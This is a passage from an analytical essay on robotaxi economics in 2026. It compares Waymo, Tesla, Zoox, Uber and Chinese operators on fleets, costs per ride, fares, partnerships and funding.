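App data also suggest that people will try whichever service reaches them. According to the analytics firm Apptopia, Zoox roughly doubled its monthly active users between January and June 2026, and its share of users across the Waymo, Tesla and Zoox apps rose from 15 percent to a quarter. Most of the growth came after Zoox greatly expanded its service areas in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Its rides in San Francisco were free, and it had only about 100 vehicles, so its share of rides must have been far smaller. Still, many people were evidently willing to install a second app, which takes only a minute.

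### Austin, where Waymo and Tesla both drive without a driver

Waymo and Tesla have competed directly in Austin longer than in any other city. Waymo arrived first, in March 2025, and grew quickly because it was on Uber. By the last week of that month, it was providing about a fifth of all Uber rides in the city, according to YipitData figures in Sherwood News. Platform Aeronaut's *Waymo+Uber Market Dynamics as Tesla Tests the Robotaxi Waters* calculated that Uber, including Waymo's cars, had taken almost seven percentage points of market share from Lyft by the time Tesla launched that June.

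For about a year, Tesla was too small to affect Waymo much. Then it began adding the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. The Texas Tribune reported in early September 2026 that Tesla had just over 200 driverless cars across all its cities. In October, Tesla said it had more than 300 Cybercabs operating in Austin alone, according to IT之家. In about half a year, Tesla's Austin fleet had grown from a fifth the size of Waymo's to a similar size.

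Tesla's mileage grew as well. In the week ending October 18, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor, 30 percent more than the week before. Elon Musk compared this with Waymo's average of 406,000 and wrote that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that the Waymo figure covered April through June, while Tesla's came from its best week. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so a fair comparison for the fall isn't possible yet.

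The figures suggest that Tesla's cars in Austin were no longer mostly idle. Divided among 300 cars, 438,000 miles in a week is about 1,460 miles per car. Waymo's weekly average in the spring was roughly 1,350 to 1,600, depending on how many cars it had. Tesla also had some Model Ys in the city, so its true average was lower, but it was probably much closer to Waymo's than the national figures imply. Mileage doesn't measure how many passengers either company carried.

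Waymo has not visibly retreated from Austin, where its fleet grew from more than 250 cars in the spring to more than 300 in September. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published rides by city, and the wait times were measured before Tesla expanded. So it is too early to know whether Tesla has taken riders from Waymo, taken them from Uber's human drivers, or mostly provided trips that people would not otherwise have taken, as early Waymo riders' extra trips would suggest.

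Tesla has so far chosen to cover a larger area than Waymo rather than match its density. At the start of December, it expanded its Austin zone from 443 to 689 square miles, mainly into northern suburbs such as Round Rock. If 300 cars were spread evenly over that zone, one would take 6.7 minutes to reach a passenger, compared with 3.1 minutes in Waymo's 150 square miles. To match Waymo's density throughout its zone, Tesla would need almost 1,400 cars in Austin, slightly more than its estimated national fleet. But it can keep most of its cars near the center, and IT之家 reports that riders can't order cars in some parts of the zone.

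A suburban resident outside Waymo's service area may have only Tesla, while someone downtown can choose between the two. The first company to launch in a city therefore doesn't always cover the largest area there.

Tesla is trying to repeat this elsewhere. It already uses Cybercabs in Dallas, and Kothari reports that it will introduce them in Miami on December 10. IT之家 reports that the whole fleet has recently driven about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times its mid-October rate. If all those miles are driverless, Tesla now drives about 1.6 million driverless miles a week, compared with Waymo's 6 million.

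## If rivals match the technology, who earns the profit?

If several companies offer equally good driverless rides, passengers will probably get most of the savings from removing the driver, through lower fares. The companies most likely to earn a profit are those with something rivals can't easily get, such as much cheaper cars or customers who always open their app. Waymo probably earns more from a ride today than the ride itself costs, largely because human drivers still give most rides, which keeps fares high. It doesn't yet earn enough to cover its development costs.

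### How competition affects fares

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described two companies that sell the same product at the same cost, where either could supply the whole market. Each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so even with only two competitors, the price falls until it equals cost and neither earns a profit.

A robotaxi company can't win every customer, because its fleet can carry only so many people. Suppose a city's residents would take 200,000 rides a day if they were free, and 10,000 fewer for each dollar of fare. Each ride costs the company $8, including $5 to run the car and $3 toward its purchase price. If two companies each have enough cars for 40,000 rides a day, both can fill their cars at a fare of $12. Neither gains by charging less, since it has no cars for the extra customers, and each makes a profit of $160,000 a day.

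Now suppose each company buys enough cars to provide 150,000 rides, the total demand at $5. The fare can then fall to $5, which covers the running costs but not the cost of the cars. The companies would keep the cars on the road because a parked car earns nothing. Airlines have often had this problem after buying too many planes. Companies with equal technology can therefore still profit while cars are scarce, but a race for market share may lead them to buy too many.

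A company with a better service can also earn a profit. If everyone thinks a Waymo ride is worth $2 more than a Tesla ride, Waymo can charge about $2 more without losing its passengers. That amount shrinks as Tesla improves, even if Waymo's service doesn't get worse.

For now, ride-hailing fares depend largely on the cost of human drivers. Even in San Francisco, robotaxis have only about 15 percent of ride-hailing spending, so most fares still have to cover a driver's pay. A robotaxi company with lower costs can charge roughly what Uber charges and keep the difference. Once there are enough robotaxis to replace most drivers, fares will depend on what robotaxis cost instead.

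### Teece's argument about scarce assets

The economist David Teece, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), asked why inventors so often earn less from an invention than other firms do. If patents or secrecy protect the invention, the inventor can charge for it. If the invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get, such as distribution. RC Cola was the first to sell cola in cans and the first to sell a diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both almost at once, and they had far better distribution.

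Not every complementary asset brings its owner a profit. Teece calls an asset generic if it serves many purposes and many firms can supply it, like an ordinary factory. The inventor can rent one cheaply. Few suppliers offer specialized assets, so their owners can ask the inventor for a large share of the profit. Teece advises inventors to own specialized assets if they can afford to, and to use contractors for the rest.

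Car manufacturing has been closer to a generic asset than a scarce one for Waymo, which has used vehicles from Chrysler, Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai, so no single carmaker can demand much of the fare. Manufacturing would become scarce if Tesla could build a suitable car for far less than anyone else. Access to riders is harder to classify, because Uber has more than 200 million customers but Waymo has built most of its business through its own app.

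The scarcest asset today is a driving system that works without a driver, and Waymo has the most proven one in the United States. If rivals match it, other assets will matter more.

### What does a robotaxi ride cost?

The cost of carrying a passenger one mile depends on the vehicle's price P, the miles it lasts L, its running cost per mile r, and the share of its miles with a passenger u:

cost per passenger mile = (P / L + r) / u

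A car that drives Waymo's average of about 190 miles a day would cover roughly 350,000 miles in five years. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California cars carried passengers for 52 percent of their miles, and the average ride was 4.25 miles. The table adds running costs. The number of remote requests comes from Waymo's California reports, but the prices are rough assumptions because American operators don't publish theirs.

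| Running cost | Assumption | Cost per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and depot work | $50 a day | $0.26 |
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | $0.12 |
| Charging | 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at 25 cents each | $0.10 |
| Repairs and tires | 10 cents a mile | $0.10 |
| Remote assistance | 4.9 requests per 1,000 miles at $2 each | $0.01 |
| Total | | $0.59 |

Vehicle prices vary much more. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* says operators have to finance vehicles costing between $50,000 and $175,000. Waymo doesn't publish what it pays, but outside estimates for its older Jaguars are toward the top of that range, and its newer vehicles should be cheaper. In October 2024, Elon Musk promised that Tesla's Cybercab would cost less than $30,000. That year, Baidu gave a price of 204,600 yuan (about $28,000) for its RT6 robotaxi.

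| Vehicle | Price | Vehicle cost per mile | Total cost per mile | Cost of an average ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Sacra's range | $175,000 | $0.50 | $1.09 | $8.90 |
| Mid-priced robotaxi | $80,000 | $0.23 | $0.82 | $6.70 |
| Tesla Cybercab, at the promised price | $30,000 | $0.09 | $0.68 | $5.50 |
| Baidu RT6, with American running costs | $28,000 | $0.08 | $0.67 | $5.50 |

The vehicle's price matters most when it is high. A $175,000 car accounts for almost half the cost of a ride, while a $30,000 Cybercab accounts for about an eighth. Replacing the $175,000 car with an $80,000 one saves $2.20 a ride, and switching from that to a Cybercab saves another $1.20. Waymo can therefore eliminate most of its cost disadvantage without a car as cheap as Tesla's. Durability also matters less for a cheap car. Halving each vehicle's lifespan would add $4.10 to the cost of a ride in the $175,000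 car, but only 70 cents in a Cybercab.

Once cars are cheap, depot work and empty miles matter more. If a Cybercab had a passenger for only 40 percent of its miles, an average ride would cost $7.20, more than a ride in an $80,000 car that had a passenger for 52 percent of its miles, as Waymo's cars do. Density could therefore be worth as much to Waymo as cheap manufacturing is to Tesla. The Cybercab also has only two seats, so it can't carry a group of three.

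Remote assistance adds little to the cost of a ride. Even ten times as many requests would add only about 70 cents, so a follower with less capable software could still compete on cost if its cars were safe. But a safety monitor in the car would add $12.50 to each ride, assuming the monitor costs $25 an hour and the car gives two rides an hour.

Sacra puts the cost per mile higher, at about $1.40 for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla, so the example probably leaves out some expenses. But Tesla's cost is roughly 40 to 60 cents a mile lower in both estimates. If the two services were equally good and Tesla had plenty of cars, Tesla could set a fare at which it made money and Waymo's older cars did not.

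### Break-even claims in China

Chinese companies have shown that robotaxis can cover their direct costs at very low fares. In November 2025, Pony.ai announced that its newest robotaxis had broken even in Guangzhou. On average, each car gave 23 rides and brought in 299 yuan (about $42) a day, or 13 yuan ($1.80) a ride.

Pony.ai's calculation includes the car's depreciation and daily expenses such as charging and remote assistance. It leaves out research and head-office costs, which are much larger than the robotaxis' revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, the whole company lost about $62 million on revenue of $25 million, of which robotaxi services brought in less than $7 million. The calculation also covers only one city and the company's cheapest generation of cars.

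Baidu said in late 2025 that Apollo Go had broken even per vehicle in Wuhan, where taxi fares are about 30 percent lower than in Beijing or Shanghai. It did not publish the calculation, so outsiders can't check which expenses it included. Like Pony.ai's claim, Baidu's doesn't mean the robotaxi business as a whole makes money.

These results depend on low running costs in China as well as cheap vehicles. If a Pony.ai car cost 300,000 yuan and lasted six years, the vehicle would cost 137 yuan a day, leaving 162 yuan (about $23) for all other costs. Running costs in the American example are about $112 a day. A Chinese company that brought its cars to London or Abu Dhabi would still have cheap vehicles but would have to pay local wages.

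Waymo's cars are about as busy as Pony.ai's but bring in far more money. In September 2026, its California fleet gave roughly 24 rides per car per day. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, when it gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about $17 a ride. At that fare, 24 rides bring in around $400 a day, almost ten times as much as a car in Guangzhou. High American fares allow Waymo to use expensive cars and make the United States attractive to any follower that is allowed to operate there.

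### What have fares done so far?

Waymo began as a premium service. In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* reports that Obi's first study, from spring 2025, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost 41 percent more than Lyft and 31 percent more than Uber. Axios reports the fares from Obi's second study, which ran from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026.

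| Average fare in San Francisco | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −4% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |
| Tesla, with a safety monitor | Not yet available | $8.17 | |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31 to 13 percent, mostly because Uber raised its fares. According to Sherwood News, the premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips. Passengers don't tip a robotaxi, and a 15 percent tip would have raised the cost of the average Uber ride to $20.09, slightly more than Waymo's. These figures show little sign that competition was pushing Waymo's fares down toward its costs, though they are almost a year old and predate Tesla's expansion in Texas.

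Passengers may pay extra for Waymo because they like the service or because it is new. In Obi's first survey, 70 percent of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft, and about 43 percent of all respondents were willing to pay more for it. Tesla and Zoox could benefit from the same preference.

Tesla charged a little over half as much as Lyft and less than half as much as Uber or Waymo. Tesla's rides rarely cost more than $10, according to Obi, and Axios notes that its fares did not rise with demand. Tesla can't have made a profit at these fares with a paid monitor in every car, but it had only about 156 cars in the area, so the discount cost it little. If each car gave 15 rides a day, Tesla gave up about $150,000 a week by charging $9.30 less than Uber. Waymo would have given up about $2.9 million a week by matching Tesla's fare on the 250,000 weekly rides that Sacra estimates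 it gave in San Francisco.

Waymo didn't need to match Tesla's low fare, because Tesla had too few cars to serve many people. A low fare from a small fleet attracts attention and shows what people will use, but it doesn't set the price for the whole city. Tesla's fares will be a better test of competition where it has hundreds of driverless cars, as in Austin.

Zoox used free rides similarly, then stopped undercutting its rivals once it could charge. It started paid service in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, after 11 months of free rides. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that fares would be similar to other ride-hailing services' "comfort" tier, which typically costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride. TechSpot later described them as slightly higher than standard Uber and Lyft fares. With about 100 vehicles in total, Zoox can probably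 fill its cars without low fares, much like the companies with small fleets in the example above.

### Why Waymo wants its own app

Uber and Lyft are trying to sell rides in cars from many developers. When Waymo opened in Atlanta through Uber in June 2025, customers who ordered an Uber could be matched with a Waymo or ask for a human driver instead, according to Fortune (2025). The partnership let Uber offer driverless rides without developing the technology, and Waymo didn't have to advertise a new app to reach Uber's customers.

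Customers can't be sure of getting the service they want. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called this "a little bit of a crapshoot" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She said that people who knew Waymo from San Francisco wanted to use the same app elsewhere, and that it was important for Waymo to have its own relationship with riders.

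Waymo also has a financial reason to sell rides through its own app. Waymo and Uber don't publish how they divide fares, but suppose Uber kept 20 percent of a $17 ride that cost Waymo $8.90 to provide. Waymo would have $4.70 left, compared with $8.10 if it sold the ride itself. Some of the difference would go to marketing and customer service, but the rest would be profit. Having its own app also lets Waymo sell subscriptions and decide which customers get a car first.

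Waymo has tended to use partners when it is small and leave them as it grows. It offered some rides through Lyft in Phoenix in 2019, then stopped once its own app was open to everyone there, according to Value the Markets' *Waymo's robotaxi expansion will get a Lyft in Nashville next year*. Its partnership with Uber in Phoenix ended in mid-2026 after nearly three years. By the time it gave Uber notice in Austin and Atlanta that July, it was operating in 11 other metropolitan areas without Uber, The Next Web reports. It still works with Lyft in Nashville.

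Uber was unhappy with the arrangement too. It complained of "unsustainable economics" and said Waymo had not been open about safety incidents, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, called his company's deal with Waymo a "situationship". Both companies need Waymo more than it needs them, because no other American developer can yet offer them thousands of driverless cars.

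### What could Uber and Lyft still earn?

Uber's position would improve if rivals caught up with Waymo. With five equally good suppliers competing for its customers, Uber could send them to whichever charged least. Uber is helping Waymo's rivals catch up. TechSpot reports that Uber is sending out hundreds of cars with sensors to collect driving data for its partners, and that it has taken stakes in several of those companies.

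Uber is also trying to secure vehicles before its rivals do. In March 2026 it agreed to buy 10,000 robotaxis from the electric carmaker Rivian, with an option to increase the order to as many as 50,000, if Rivian meets its development targets. Uber's closest competitors won't be able to buy driverless cars from Rivian for a time, according to Fortune (2026). In Teece's terms, Uber is tying up an asset that may become scarce. But the first cars aren't due until 2028, and nobody has yet shown that they can drive themselves.

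Uber's human drivers may be its best asset. Demand for rides is uneven, and a robotaxi bought to meet demand on Friday evenings costs just as much on a quiet Tuesday. Frank McCleary of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little points out in Smart Cities Dive that Uber's drivers pay for their own cars and tend to work when they can earn the most. Uber can therefore use robotaxis for steady demand and drivers for the peaks, an arrangement Risher calls a "hybrid network".

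The value of a hybrid network depends on what robotaxis cost. An $80,000 car that lasts five years costs about $44 a day. At 24 rides a day, that is less than $2 a ride. But an extra car needed for only four rides at the evening peak costs $11 a ride before running costs, and a human driver might well be cheaper for those four. With a $30,000 car, the cost of each peak ride falls to about $4, and it could make sense to buy enough robotaxis to cover the peak too. Cheap vehicles would therefore hurt Uber's human-driver business by lowering fares and by making drivers less useful at busy times.

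Sacra divides the industry into four kinds of business. Each would keep the profit under different conditions.

| Business | Examples | When it would earn most of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Operators with their own technology, cars and app | Waymo, Tesla, Zoox | Their service is better or cheaper, or robotaxis stay scarce |
| Suppliers of driving software | Wayve, Mobileye, Nuro | Only one or two systems work well enough |
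| Ride-hailing apps | Uber, Lyft | Many operators are equally good, and riders prefer one app |
| Companies that finance and maintain fleets | Moove, Avis | Depots, chargers and trained staff are hard to get |

Software suppliers would suffer most from equally good competitors. An operator is limited by the number of cars it has, but a supplier can copy its software into another million vehicles at almost no cost. Two suppliers with equally good systems would be much like Bertrand's two companies, and license fees could fall very low. High switching costs would limit the drop, since a carmaker has to test a new system on its own vehicles before changing supplier.

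Competition can also limit what ride-hailing apps earn. If Waymo, Tesla and Uber all have cars nearby, a passenger can compare the three apps, so none of them can charge much for matching passengers with cars. Uber would earn most if passengers didn't bother to compare apps and robotaxi companies could reach them only through Uber.

### How much money does it take to stay?

Several well-funded companies left the field because they were unwilling to keep spending before they made a profit. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. TechSpot describes the sale as part of a cost-cutting push in a year when the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's rides.

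Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022. It had more than 2,000 employees and had started testing cars without drivers in Miami and Austin that spring. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, thought profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and moved spending to driver assistance. General Motors gave similar reasons for abandoning Cruise two years later.

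Argo's technology may have been good enough to continue, but Ford would have had to pay for years of development and then for thousands of cars. Such costs have also kept the number of competitors down. A pioneer with a patient owner can benefit just by outlasting rivals that give up.

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from its owner, Alphabet, and outside investors, who valued it at $126 billion. That was about 355 times its annual revenue, by Sacra's estimate. Investors at that price expect a much larger business. Kunde (2026) reports in *Robotaxis* that the consulting firm McKinsey thinks the world robotaxi market could be worth up to $430 billion by 2035, but that is a forecast of revenue and gives little indication of profit.

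Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's losses separately. It includes them in the results of a group of businesses called Other Bets, which had an operating loss of about $4.4 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss includes a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' stock awards, which rose with Waymo's valuation. Other Bets also includes unrelated companies, such as the drone-delivery service Wing, so its totals are a rough upper limit on Waymo's losses. Alphabet earned more than $100 billion in 2025 and can afford these losses.

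Waymo's remaining rivals are also rich. Uber produced about $10.1 billion in free cash flow in the year to June 2026, TechSpot reports, and plans to spend roughly that amount over several years to deploy 120,000 autonomous vehicles. The Financial Times had earlier reported that Uber had committed more than $7.5 billion to fleets and more than $2.5 billion to stakes in other companies, according to The Business Standard's *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*. $7.5 billion divided among 120,000 vehicles is $62,500 each. The Lucid Gravity, one of the cars Uber plans to use, starts at about $80,000 without the driving system, according to Fortune (2025). Uber therefore probably expects partners or lenders to pay for some of the cars.

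Uber's fleet is far behind the plan. The company expects about 700 driverless vehicles on its platform at the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, would prefer that Uber's partners own the cars, but thinks this is becoming less likely as Waymo enters more cities alone. Uber could end up paying for its own fleet just as competition pushes fares down.

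Lower fares would also make it much harder for Waymo to recover its development costs. At $17 a ride and a direct cost of $8.90, Waymo would need about 2.4 million rides a week to cover each $1 billion a year of research and overhead, and it has confirmed only a little over half a million. If fares fell to $10, it would need more than 17 million rides a week with the same cars, or about 5.8 million with cars costing $80,000.
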